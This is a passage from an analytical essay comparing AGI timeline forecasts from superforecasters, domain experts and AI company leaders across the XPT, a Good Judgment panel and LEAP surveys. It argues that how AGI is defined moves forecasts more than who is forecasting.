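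The method assumes that respondents understand each description in the same way and apply the same standard to the descriptions as to the main question. The argument over LEAP's slow scenario casts doubt on the first assumption, because readers interpreted its long, detailed paragraphs very differently. Vignettes for AGI would probably need to include a system's failure rate, its price and samples of its work. The second assumption could fail if people judge a particular system more strictly than they judge AGI in the abstract.

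No published survey seems to have used anchoring vignettes for AGI. The scenarios in LEAP look similar, but respondents chose among them without saying which, if any, they would call AGI. Karger and colleagues' survey included a short quiz about current AI, with questions such as how long a software task the best systems could complete. A quiz can identify people whose knowledge is out of date, but not people who know the facts and set a different standard. LEAP's researchers also tested versions of the scenario question with a section on current capabilities. One of them noted that people answer less carefully when such additions make a survey longer.

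The shortest vignettes would just name a real system. For example, researchers could ask insiders and superforecasters whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI and, if not, what it would have to do to qualify. Respondents could try the system before answering, so they would rely less on anyone's description.

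## The same superforecasters under different definitions

Two panels of superforecasters have each forecast more than one kind of advanced AI, so their answers show how much the same people's forecasts change when the threshold does. One panel took part in the XPT in 2022. Good Judgment assembled the other to review a report on AI risk and collected the panel's final forecasts in May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT came out.

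The Forecasting Research Institute later found that both XPT groups had underestimated AI progress, so the probabilities below are probably too low. The differences between two answers from the same people may be more reliable.

### The XPT's four thresholds

XPT participants answered questions about two thresholds during the tournament and two more in a follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023.

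| Short name | What has to happen | Asked in |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | Developers train, test and make public one unified system that can reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across diverse fields, solve interview-level problems from the APPS programming benchmark, and learn *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | Tournament |
| Bostrom affirms AGI | Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | Tournament |
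| Labor-replacing AGI | "Cheap AI systems are fully substitutable for human labor", or AI brings about a comparably profound transformation, economic or otherwise | Follow-up |
| Growth-defined TAI | World output in some year exceeds 115% of the highest output in any earlier full year | Follow-up |

World output has grown by roughly 3% a year in recent decades, so the last threshold requires growth about five times faster than normal.

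Participants had more reason to be careful in the tournament than in the follow-up, where they answered alone and earned nothing for accuracy. In the tournament, they worked in teams, wrote out their reasoning and could win prizes if it was good. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

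The next table gives the median answers Hadshar reports, with the number of respondents in brackets. A range in brackets means the number of respondents varied between parts of a question. "All experts" includes the AI experts and specialists in nuclear, biological and general existential risk.

| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI, median date | 2060 (32–34) | 2046 (23–24) | 2046 (9) |
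| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% (27–32) | 3% (12–15) | 9% (5) |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% (27–32) | 45.5% (12–15) | 46% (5) |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% (27–32) | 85% (12–15) | 87% (5) |
| Labor-replacing AGI by 2070 | 13% (78) | 25% (59) | 20% (23) |
| Growth-defined TAI by 2070 | 3.8% (78) | 16% (58) | 15% (23) |

The superforecasters gave a later date or a lower chance than either group of experts in every row. But their own answers vary so much that the forecast reported depends heavily on which answers a writer uses. Largely the same people gave an even chance by 2060 when asked about advanced AI and a 13% chance by 2070 in the follow-up survey.

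The larger sample in the follow-up doesn't explain this. Hadshar also calculated the tournament medians using only the participants who later answered the follow-up, and the dates for advanced AI were still 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for both groups of experts.

In the teams' written reasons, some forecasters allowed for awkward tests and hesitant judges. One team expected to wait until a far more capable system had the four abilities as a by-product, and thought its makers might not bother to prove that it could play *Montezuma's Revenge*. On the Bostrom question, a team listed "Nick Bostrom Convincing" as a possible obstacle, separate from building AGI. Some forecasters also answered "never" for the latest date in their range because they put the chance of human extinction above 5%.

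Other reasons had nothing to do with wording. Metaculus users forecast 2043 even for the site's harder AGI question. One team knew this but still preferred a later date, because it believed those users were underestimating how hard it is for one system to do several different things well.

### Definitions compared with groups

The four thresholds are easiest to compare at 2070, the year the follow-up asked about. Straight lines between the tournament answers give rough figures for that year. For example, superforecasters gave Bostrom's affirmation a 20.5% chance by 2050 and a 74.8% chance by 2100, which puts 2070 at about 42%. For advanced AI, the line runs from the date with a 50% chance to the date with a 95% chance, which was 2120 for superforecasters.

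Percentage points can hide large relative differences between small probabilities. Moves from 3.8% to 16% and from 13% to 25% both add about 12 points, but the first makes the event more than four times as likely and the second not quite twice as likely. Odds avoid this problem. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 20% chance has odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25.

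| By 2070 | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts | Superforecasters and all experts differ by | Ratio of their odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | About 58% | About 71% | About 70% | 13 points | 1.8 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI | About 42% | About 61% | About 62% | 19 points | 2.2 |
| Labor-replacing AGI | 13% | 25% | 20% | 12 points | 2.2 |
| Growth-defined TAI | 3.8% | 16% | 15% | 12 points | 4.8 |
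| **Top row minus bottom row** | 54 points | 55 points | 55 points | | |
| **Ratio of top and bottom odds** | 35 | 13 | 13 | | |

Superforecasters' and experts' forecasts each fall by about 55 percentage points between the easiest threshold and the hardest, while the two groups never differ by more than about 20 points on any one threshold. Measured as odds, the change between thresholds is a factor of 35 for superforecasters and 13 for experts, and the difference between the groups is at most a factor of 5. The definition therefore affected the forecast more than the forecaster's group did.

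This result doesn't depend on the straight lines. Superforecasters thought advanced AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, so their figure for 2070 must be at least 50%, which is 46 points above their figure for growth-defined TAI.

The superforecasters still give lower probabilities than the other group on all four thresholds, and the gap in odds is widest on the hardest one. Even when both groups answer the same question, the gap on one threshold may therefore be a poor guide to the gap on another.

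The evidence that definitions explain the gap is much weaker if we use only the follow-up's two thresholds, which appeared in the same survey with the same deadline. Superforecasters and all experts both give growth-defined TAI a probability 9 points lower than labor-replacing AGI, and AI experts give it one 5 points lower. Superforecasters and all experts differ by 12 points on each threshold. The change of definition lowers superforecasters' odds by a factor of 3.8 and experts' by a factor of only 1.8. On these two questions, group membership matters about as much as the definition, or more.

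Most of the 54-point spread appears only when we compare tournament answers with follow-up answers. The follow-up used different wording, but it also had no teams, prizes or scoring. Perhaps superforecasters became more pessimistic about AGI because they were answering quickly and alone.

One question appeared in both the tournament and the follow-up, which gives a rough check on the effect of the new format. It asked whether world output would exceed 115% of any earlier year's by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 2.75% in the tournament, from 34 people, and 3% in the follow-up, from 78. Their answer hardly changed when the wording stayed the same, so the new format probably isn't the main reason for the drop from about 42% for Bostrom's affirmation to 13% for labor-replacing AGI. Format might affect AGI forecasts more, though, because forecasters can base an estimate of growth on a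 long historical record and have no such record for AGI. ChatGPT came out early in the follow-up period, but that should have raised forecasts, so it can't explain the drop.

The AI experts' forecasts fail the same check badly. Five experts gave the growth question a median of 25% in the tournament, while 23 gave it a median of 5% in the follow-up. The median of five forecasts is the third-highest, so it can move a long way when one or two people change their minds or drop out. The standard deviation of the AI experts' forecasts about Bostrom also roughly tripled during the tournament, while the superforecasters' shrank by 42%. The 46% that AI experts gave Bostrom's affirmation by 2050 is therefore very rough.

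Most of these experts were not insiders, whose forecasts could be much further from the superforecasters'. For instance, an insider who gave labor-replacing AGI an 80% chance by 2070 would have odds about 27 times the superforecasters', which is close to the 35-fold effect of changing the definition. In the XPT, definitions mattered more than the difference between superforecasters and experts, but that isn't enough to show that definitions explain the headline gap between superforecasters and insiders.

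### Sensitive to definitions, or inconsistent?

A sceptic could say that the superforecasters had no settled view. Someone who makes up a new number for each question will also give different answers under different definitions, without thinking about what the definitions mean.

Some participants certainly contradicted themselves. Growth-defined TAI is simply a year of growth above 15%, so its chance by 2070 can't be higher than the chance of such a year by 2100. All three groups nevertheless gave the shorter period the higher chance in the follow-up:

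| Same event, different label | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Transformative AI" by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |
| Growth above 15% by 2100 | 3% | 10% | 5% |
| Ratio of odds | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3.4 |

Using medians didn't cause this, because if every person had given 2100 at least as high a chance as 2070, the median for 2100 would have been at least as high too. The label probably caused it, because "transformative AI" prompts people to think about machines, while a question about world output prompts them to think about economic history.

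The follow-up also asked how strongly people agreed that "AGI will arise within the next 50 years", which meant by the end of 2072. About 38% of superforecasters agreed or strongly agreed, but only about 26% had given labor-replacing AGI a chance of 50% or more by 2070. Among experts the figures were 61% and 36%. At least 12% of the superforecasters, or about nine people, therefore agreed that AGI would arise while giving labor-replacing AGI less than an even chance by 2070. The two extra years can hardly account for that. These people may have had an easier kind of AGI in mind when they read the short statement, in which case they had switched definitions without saying so rather than contradicted themselves.

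Another of Hadshar's comparisons makes the superforecasters' answers look more inconsistent than they are. XPT superforecasters had forecast several quantities that researchers use to predict transformative AI (TAI), such as spending on AI training. Hadshar put these forecasts into Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which estimates the computing power TAI would need by comparing it with the human brain and with evolution. The model gave about a 35% chance that this much computing power would be attainable by 2070, nine times the chance the superforecasters gave when asked directly about TAI defined by economic growth.

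*XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* finds a similar result with a second model, from Epoch AI, which extrapolates from trends in spending and algorithms. The superforecasters expected spending to grow by only 6% to 11% a year, against Epoch's default of 34% to 91%. Even with this slower growth, the model gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 according to the post's results table, or 35% according to its text.

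But neither model uses 15% growth as its threshold. Cotra's transformative AI is software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch's Direct Approach model concerns AI with human-level performance on a transformative task. The superforecasters supplied only some of the inputs, and their comments during the tournament suggest that they would have rejected the Direct Approach model's assumptions. They could consistently forecast training budgets while doubting that a formula can turn those budgets into a date.

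Inconsistency alone explains the overall pattern poorly. All three groups put the four thresholds in the same order, with advanced AI the most likely and growth-defined TAI the least, which random answers wouldn't produce. The order also makes sense, because an AI could pass four tests long before it could cheaply replace every worker, and it could replace workers without making world output grow by 15% in a year.

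Relabeling the growth question changed the superforecasters' odds by a factor of 1.3, far too little to account for a factor of 35. It changed the AI experts' odds by a factor of 3.4, so inconsistency could explain a fair part of their 13-fold spread. The superforecasters were more consistent than the experts, but their odds moved more when the threshold changed.

### Good Judgment's 80% and 40%

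Good Judgment's panel of superforecasters provides a cleaner test because its two forecasts share a deadline and a final round. Open Philanthropy paid $231,000 for the panel to review a report by Joe Carlsmith, one of its analysts, on whether power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith's argument starts from the premise that by 2070 it will be possible and financially feasible to build APS systems, which have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring great power today, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans based on a model of the world, and it understands reasonably well what it could achieve by gaining power over people and its surroundings.

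The panel also forecast AGI, using a definition close to one that Nick Beckstead of the Future Fund, a grantmaker, published in September 2022 for a prize competition. AGI exists when, for any person who can do any job, some computer program can do the same job for $25 an hour or less, though it needn't be the same program each time. AI also counts if it transforms the world as profoundly as such programs would. Beckstead's version describes a world with companies run entirely by AI, including the managers.

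| Good Judgment panel, May 2023 | By 2043 | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems possible and financially feasible | Not asked | 80% | Not asked |
| AGI exists | 12% | 40% | 60% |

The superforecasters' probability for 2070 halves when the question changes from APS systems to AGI, so the definition accounts for a difference of 40 points, or a factor of six in odds. The panel was also more confident in the capability premise than Carlsmith, who gave it 65%, which shows that superforecasters do not always expect less from AI than someone who studies its dangers professionally.

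Good Judgment asked for probabilities, so it takes some arithmetic to express the effect in years. A straight line between 40% in 2070 and 60% in 2100 gives AGI an even chance by about 2085. For APS systems there is only one figure. If the chance of reaching the threshold is the same every year from 2023, call it *q*, then an 80% chance after 47 years means:

(1 − *q*)⁴⁷ = 0.2, so *q* ≈ 3.4% a year

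At that rate, the chance of APS systems reaches 50% after about 20 years, in 2043. The panel's AGI forecasts imply a yearly chance that rises over time, and the same pattern for APS systems would move the date to about 2050. The dates under the two definitions are then 35 to 42 years apart. We can't subtract this gap from the 32 years between Hassabis's forecast and the XPT superforecasters', because the XPT date of 2060 came from another panel and used a much easier threshold than AI that can do any job. But the gap shows that changing the definition can move superforecasters' forecasts by decades.

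It is less clear whether the two questions should get such different answers. To be consistent, the panel has to see about a 40% chance that in 2070 somebody could build APS systems but AGI does not exist. This could happen because the capability premise requires only that such systems be feasible, and a government might forbid them or developers might decide not to build them. A system could also surpass the best scientists and engineers but still be hopeless at nursing or plumbing, or cost far more than $25 an hour.

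The second half of the AGI definition makes this harder to believe. AI that outperforms the best human scientists might well transform the world as much as AI that can do every job. Beckstead says that AI wouldn't have to replace every worker and that automating scientific research would probably be enough. Even human extinction caused by AI would count. A superforecaster who fully considered the second half of the AGI definition should have put the two forecasts closer together. Many may have remembered the more vivid half, a program that can do anybody's job for $25 an hour, and forgotten the alternative.

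The report itself may also have widened the gap between the two answers. It argues at length for the capability premise, as the first step toward catastrophe, and a reader can easily accept that step while rejecting later ones, as the panel did. The panel was more confident than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less confident about the last three, and gave the whole argument a 1% chance of being right, compared with Carlsmith's original 5%.

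The panel's members also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. In the first round, 21 superforecasters worked separately, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts. The group's forecasts for the capability premise ranged from 5% to more than 90%, with a median of 67.5%. The median was 75% among the AI experts and 60% among the others. One AI expert gave two forecasts because "strategic awareness" could be read in two ways. The panel's figure reached 80% only after the forecasters had discussed the questions on a shared platform, others had joined them, and everyone had been able to update their forecasts in May 2023.

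Good Judgment's AGI question also had nearly the same wording as the XPT follow-up's question about labor-replacing AGI, so both probably come from Beckstead's definition. Yet Good Judgment's panel gave AGI a 40% chance by 2070, while the XPT superforecasters gave it 13%. The odds implied by these forecasts differ by a factor of 4.5, about twice the difference between XPT superforecasters and XPT experts on the same question.

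Several things could have made Good Judgment's panel more optimistic about AI than the XPT's forecasters. Its members had studied a long report on the subject and argued with one another, and many had expertise in AI. They gave their final answers after GPT-4's release in March 2023, whereas the XPT follow-up closed in February. The XPT question also said only that AI must be "cheap", and some respondents may have imagined a price well below $25 an hour. The effect of the definition is therefore better measured within Good Judgment's own panel, where it was 40 points, than by subtracting the XPT's 13% from Good Judgment's 80%, which gives 67.

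## Superforecasters and experts given the same question

Forecasts from different panels are hard to compare because the wording, date and respondents all differ. LEAP avoids most of this problem by giving superforecasters and experts the same questions in the same few weeks. On its spring 2026 question about AGI, the two groups gave almost the same date, with the superforecasters' date slightly earlier.

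LEAP pays both groups for each survey and gives prizes for accuracy and for good written explanations, so both have reasons to answer carefully. Superforecasters earn half as much per survey as experts, but Murphy and colleagues report that the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each of the first three surveys, about twice as long as the median expert.

### The 2026 AGI question

LEAP's eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

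- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

A professional at the 90th percentile is better than about nine in ten colleagues. The system may fail at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, but not at a whole occupation. One occupation that is hard to automate could therefore delay AGI by years, as in AI Impacts' question about full automation of labor. The cost condition is looser than AI Impacts'. If a lawyer costs $100 an hour, the system may cost up to $500 for the same work.

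Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists. They then said when they would expect this if it does happen.

| Median answer | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance before 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| If it happens, 25% chance by | 2039 | Not in the institute's summary |
| If it happens, 50% chance by | 2050 | 2047 |
| If it happens, 75% chance by | 2065 | Not in the institute's summary |

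The two groups' forecasts were three years apart, which is small compared with the 26 years between the experts' 25% and 75% dates, so the groups effectively agreed.

A footnote in the institute's summary defines the threshold differently, as the first year a commercial system "outperforms the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This is stricter in one respect, because beating the best radiologist is harder than beating nine in ten radiologists. But it sets no limit on cost, and a system could meet it while failing at a few whole occupations. The footnote looks like a loose paraphrase, and panelists probably answered the fuller version. Quoting 2047 with the footnote's wording may therefore attribute to superforecasters a forecast of superhuman AI that they never made.

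### What "conditional" hides

The dates 2047 and 2050 are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, so they leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't, or that most panelists never agree that it has. The XPT's date of 2060 has no such condition.

To find the experts' overall median, call *G(t)* the chance that AGI has arrived by year *t* if it arrives before 2100. The overall chance by year *t* is then:

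*F(t)* = 0.8 × *G(t)*

*F(t)* reaches 50% when *G(t)* reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so the overall median is about 2057 by linear interpolation.

Applying the same multiplication to the experts' other dates gives overall chances of AGI of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. It would therefore be wrong to report that experts think AGI is as likely as not by 2050.

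The superforecasters' overall median depends on how far their forecast extends beyond 2047. If their 75% date came 15 years after their 50% date, as the experts' did, their overall median would be about 2054. A 10-year gap would make it 2052, and a 25-year gap would make it 2059.

When both dates are unconditional, the superforecasters' AGI date has moved only about six years earlier since the XPT, not the 13 years suggested by the change from 2060 to 2047. They may still have changed their minds by much more than six years, because LEAP's threshold is far harder to meet than the XPT's four tests. Using the unconditional date also widens the gap between the superforecasters and Demis Hassabis, who forecasts AGI in 2028 or 2029, from about 18 years to about 26.

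People who give the same conditional date for AGI can disagree widely about how likely it is to arrive before 2100. In the next table, only that probability changes, and the experts' conditional dates stay the same.

| Chance of AGI before 2100 | Point needed on the conditional forecast | Overall median |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 52.6% | 2051 |
| 90% | 55.6% | 2053 |
| 80% | 62.5% | 2057 |
| 70% | 71.4% | 2062 |
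| 60% | 83.3% | 2076 |
| 50% | 100% | 2100 |

Everyone in this table would answer "2050" to LEAP's second question. A pessimist could even give an earlier conditional date than an optimist, for instance if the pessimist believes that today's methods will produce AGI either within 15 years or never. Both groups' median chance was 80%, so this probably doesn't explain why the superforecasters gave the earlier date.

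These overall medians are approximate because they combine the group's median probability with its median dates as if one person had given all of them. If the people who gave low probabilities also tended to give early dates, the true median of everyone's overall forecasts could differ from 2057 by several years.

### Questions that leave less room for interpretation

The eighth survey also asked about a METR benchmark that rates a model by the length of the software tasks it can finish, measured by how many hours a human expert would need. LEAP's questions required an 80% success rate.

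| Median forecast | Superforecasters | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest tasks by the end of 2026 | 3.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3 hours |
| Eight-hour tasks, 50% chance by | 2028 | 2030 | 2037 |

Superforecasters were again a little faster than experts, this time on a question that doesn't depend on anyone's idea of AGI.

The answers imply a sudden slowdown. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so reaching 3.4 hours by December would mean doubling about every seven months, much as in earlier years. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes log₂(8/3.4) ≈ 1.2 more doublings. The median expert allowed four years for that, or more than three years per doubling, while superforecasters allowed two years, or about 20 months per doubling. Panelists may have expected progress to stall, or they may not have checked their two answers against each other. On 8 May, before the survey closed,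 METR credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with three hours and six minutes.

LEAP's second survey, in August and September 2025, asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. Only one had been solved by the time of the survey. Experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve another by the end of 2027, a 20% chance by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. Superforecasters and every category of expert gave similar answers.

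AI had solved two of them by the end of November 2026. Todd dates OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, to September. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. On 21 November the community behind Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

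An event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so this result alone doesn't show that the forecasts were bad. But AI researchers had been even further off. Todd reports that in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median estimate for when AI would solve a long-standing problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd's own forecast gave a 7% chance of a solution to a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

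Panelists interpreted even this question differently. Some thought AI would count as substantial help if it really sped up human work, while others noted that the rules required a contribution people probably couldn't have made without AI. Many who gave low probabilities also pointed out that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, which they thought made "yes" almost impossible by 2027 or even 2030. If the question does depend on the award, a panelist's 3% forecast for 2027 could be right even if that panelist badly misjudged AI.

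Superforecasters and experts agreed closely about the Millennium problems, and both expected AI to take far longer than it did. Their agreement about AGI could also be a shared mistake.

### How the gap narrowed

In 2025 superforecasters usually expected slower progress than experts. Murphy and colleagues compared the groups on 68 forecasts from the first three surveys that clearly related to the speed of AI progress. The two groups were statistically indistinguishable on 69% of them. Superforecasters expected less progress on 26% and more on 4%. Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen expert would forecast faster progress than a randomly chosen superforecaster about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

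A few of the differences were large. The median expert expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. Superforecasters gave the higher forecast on drug discovery. They expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in 45% of sales from recently approved US drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

The fourth survey, in November and December 2025, followed the same pattern, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Asked when three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth $10 billion, experts said 2032 and superforecasters 2033. The experts' forecasts were too low on a set of very hard programming problems. Their median forecast for the score was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%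 soon after the survey closed, though this meant solving only five of the 15 problems.

The fifth survey asked when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) rejects "bullish" as a description of the superforecasters' answers.

By spring 2026 superforecasters had largely caught up. The best evidence is a question that LEAP asked twice, nine months apart, about how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. Panelists used a scale from 5 to 10, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level changed as follows:

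| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Gap | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.19 |

The gap halved even though the wording and the people stayed the same, because superforecasters raised their forecasts about twice as much as experts did. Todd finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most over the 18 months to October 2026, which gave superforecasters more reason to revise. Part of the difference between the XPT's superforecasters and today's company leaders may therefore come from comparing old forecasts with new ones.

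The groups stayed close in the ninth survey, in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that experts gave a 62% chance, and superforecasters 70%, that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. Both groups' median date for such an event, if it happened by 2050, was 2035. Halving each probability gives an overall chance by 2035 of 31% for experts and 35% for superforecasters, a small difference that the conditional date alone again doesn't show.

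The tenth survey, in June and July, asked panelists what would happen if AI progressed at different speeds. Experts expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* notes that superforecasters expected a smaller difference between the two cases. On this question, at least, they doubted more than experts did that a given amount of AI progress would make a large difference, which is a separate matter from when AGI arrives.

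The makeup of the expert panel also changed between tournaments. In the XPT, the experts' median date for advanced AI was 14 years earlier than the superforecasters', while in LEAP their AGI date was three years later than the superforecasters'. Superforecasters probably did become more optimistic relative to experts, but LEAP's panel has many more economists and policy researchers than the XPT's, so the reversal could partly reflect who counted as an expert.

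### Few of LEAP's experts are insiders

The 339 experts in LEAP's first three surveys were 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 68 economists and 76 people from the AI industry. Only 20 of the industry group worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Another 21 worked at other major AI developers or heavily funded AI companies, or had contributed to leading models. The remaining 35 were added to this group in other ways, such as through referrals.

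Murphy and colleagues found no sign that industry members as a whole expected faster progress than the other three categories of expert. They compared the four categories in pairs. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. They conclude that this raises questions about the popular idea that AI company employees are unusually optimistic. They also warn that comparisons between small groups can miss real differences.

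A minority's forecasts can have almost no effect on a median. Suppose all 20 people from the five leading companies gave earlier AGI dates than everyone else on the panel. The median of all 339 dates would then fall at the 47th percentile of the other 319, scarcely different from the median of those 319 alone. The median for the industry category would fall about a third of the way through the dates of its other 56 members. That shift would be easier to notice, but the median would still be far from the insiders' own forecast.

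Staff of the leading AI labs were also less willing to take part. They made up 18% of the people LEAP first set out to recruit but only 8% of those who answered. When the researchers gave lab staff's answers more weight, raising their share to 16%, the main results hardly changed.

That is weaker evidence than it seems. If lab staff all expected faster progress than the typical panelist, doubling their weight would move the panel's median only from about the 54th to the 60th percentile of everyone else's answers. The same adjustment also cut the share of people connected with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that is very concerned with AI risk, from 28% to 12%. If those people also expected fast progress, the two changes could have canceled out.

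The institute's summary of the eighth survey gives no separate AGI date for industry members. Such a date would be only a rough guide to what insiders expect, because most industry members don't work at the leading companies. Reporting the answers of LEAP's frontier-lab staff separately could be more informative, though a median from about 20 people would be imprecise.

### Setting leaders' claims beside LEAP's forecasts

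One of Murphy and colleagues' five main findings is that the median expert expects much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies. They admit that they "cannot directly compare" the leaders' claims with LEAP's questions, but they still consider the evidence clear. These are the main comparisons:

| Claim | LEAP forecast, 2025 | Same event? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2025: AI broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 | 23% of panelists will say in 2030 that "rapid" progress fits best | No, the forecast is a share of votes, and the scenario includes skilled robots |
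| Anthropic, March 2025: AI equal to Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by 2027 | 20% chance that AI solves or helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 | No, the forecast concerns one achievement |
| Amodei, May 2025: AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years | 2% growth in US white-collar jobs by the end of 2030 | Partly |
| Elon Musk of xAI, August 2025: agrees that AI and robots will replace all jobs by 2030 | The same 2% growth | Nearly |

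Only Musk's claim clearly conflicts with the forecast beside it. If AI and robots had replaced all jobs, white-collar employment could not have grown by 2% under any definition of AGI. Amodei's claim about unemployment is harder to test, because white-collar employment can grow while people in other occupations lose their jobs. Murphy and colleagues first report that he said AI "could" have this effect, but their comparison says he "predicts" it.

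White-collar growth of 2% would still be well below the 6.8% implied by recent trends, and a quarter of the experts expected a fall of at least 4%. The survey had no question about how much of any change AI would cause.

Murphy and colleagues suggested that Nobel-level AI by 2026 or 2027 could imply a much earlier solution to a Millennium Prize Problem than LEAP's experts expected, though they called the implication unclear. That comparison looks different now that the Navier–Stokes solution and the Riemann proof have both come in 2026.

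Hassabis had made a more specific claim in January 2025. He said that Google DeepMind and a group of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and that the result would come within a year or a year and a half, which meant July 2026 at the latest. OpenAI, rather than DeepMind, solved it two months after that, but Hassabis's date was much closer than those of most LEAP panelists.

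In their written explanations, many panelists who gave high probabilities cited Hassabis's statement as strong evidence. Most who gave low probabilities didn't mention it, and a few dismissed it as corporate talk. Others distrusted leaders because of earlier misses, such as Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code within six months and Musk's repeated promises about self-driving cars. The disagreement with Hassabis was largely about how far to trust people with inside knowledge and a commercial interest, and a clearer definition would not have settled it.

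Todd's scoring suggests that panelists discounted company leaders too heavily. He finds that developments leaders predicted in six months tended to take six to 18 months, or one to three times as long as predicted. If the same held for AGI, Hassabis's October 2026 forecast of "two to three years" would mean AGI arriving between 2028 and 2035. However, Todd's rule comes from 18 months of near-term predictions, and nobody knows whether it works for something as distant or as loosely defined as AGI.

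LEAP's 2026 definition is closer to the leaders' thresholds than anything in the 2025 comparison. The level of human ability it requires falls between Shane Legg's "minimal AGI" and Amodei's "powerful AI". Since Legg and Amodei give similar dates for those thresholds, they would probably expect a system at LEAP's level at about the same time. They might add a few years for it to go on sale at an acceptable price and for most panelists to recognize it. Neither has answered LEAP's question in a published survey.

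## Why a change of definition moves some forecasts more than others

The definition of AGI seems to affect some forecasters' answers much more than others'. Shane Legg's date for AI that matches a typical person is almost the same as Dario Amodei's date for AI that surpasses Nobel Prize winners. The XPT superforecasters' forecast for 2070, however, was about 58% on the easiest threshold and 3.8% on the hardest.

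The most likely reason is that forecasters disagree about how quickly AI will get from one threshold to the next. Someone who expects AI to speed up its own development puts all the thresholds within a few years of one another, so it hardly matters which one a question uses. Someone who expects slow adoption and persistent bottlenecks puts them decades apart, so a change of definition can move their forecast by decades.

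### Where the spacing comes from

The number of years a forecaster expects to pass between two thresholds depends on how much work separates them and how fast that work gets done. Suppose two people agree that getting from a low threshold to a high one would take 22 years at today's pace. One thinks that AI at the low threshold will take over AI research and make progress 5.5 times as fast, so he expects the gap to be 22 / 5.5 = 4 years. The other expects no speed-up, so his estimate stays at 22 years.

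Even someone who accepts the speed-up may expect a long wait. If *s* of the 22 years go on things that faster research can't hurry, such as building factories or winning customers' trust, the spacing is:

*s* + (22 − *s*) / 5.5

With *s* = 11, the answer is 13 years, and even instant research would leave 11.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that the gap between milestones will be short. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. Automated research would then produce so much progress in a single year that AI would equal the best experts in every field soon afterward, by 2030.

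Tadepalli (2026) writes in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that people who forecast later dates usually dispute the second step. They argue that an AI could be superhuman at AI research and still be held back elsewhere, for example because somebody has to collect data in each new field. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but doesn't try to settle the question.

### One gap, two correct divisions

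Different spacings cause trouble for the sum that divides a gap into a definition effect and a same-question gap. The dates in this table are invented:

| | Low threshold | High threshold | Spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 2029 | 2033 | 4 years |
| Forecaster | 2038 | 2060 | 22 years |
| Difference | 9 years | 27 years | 18 years |

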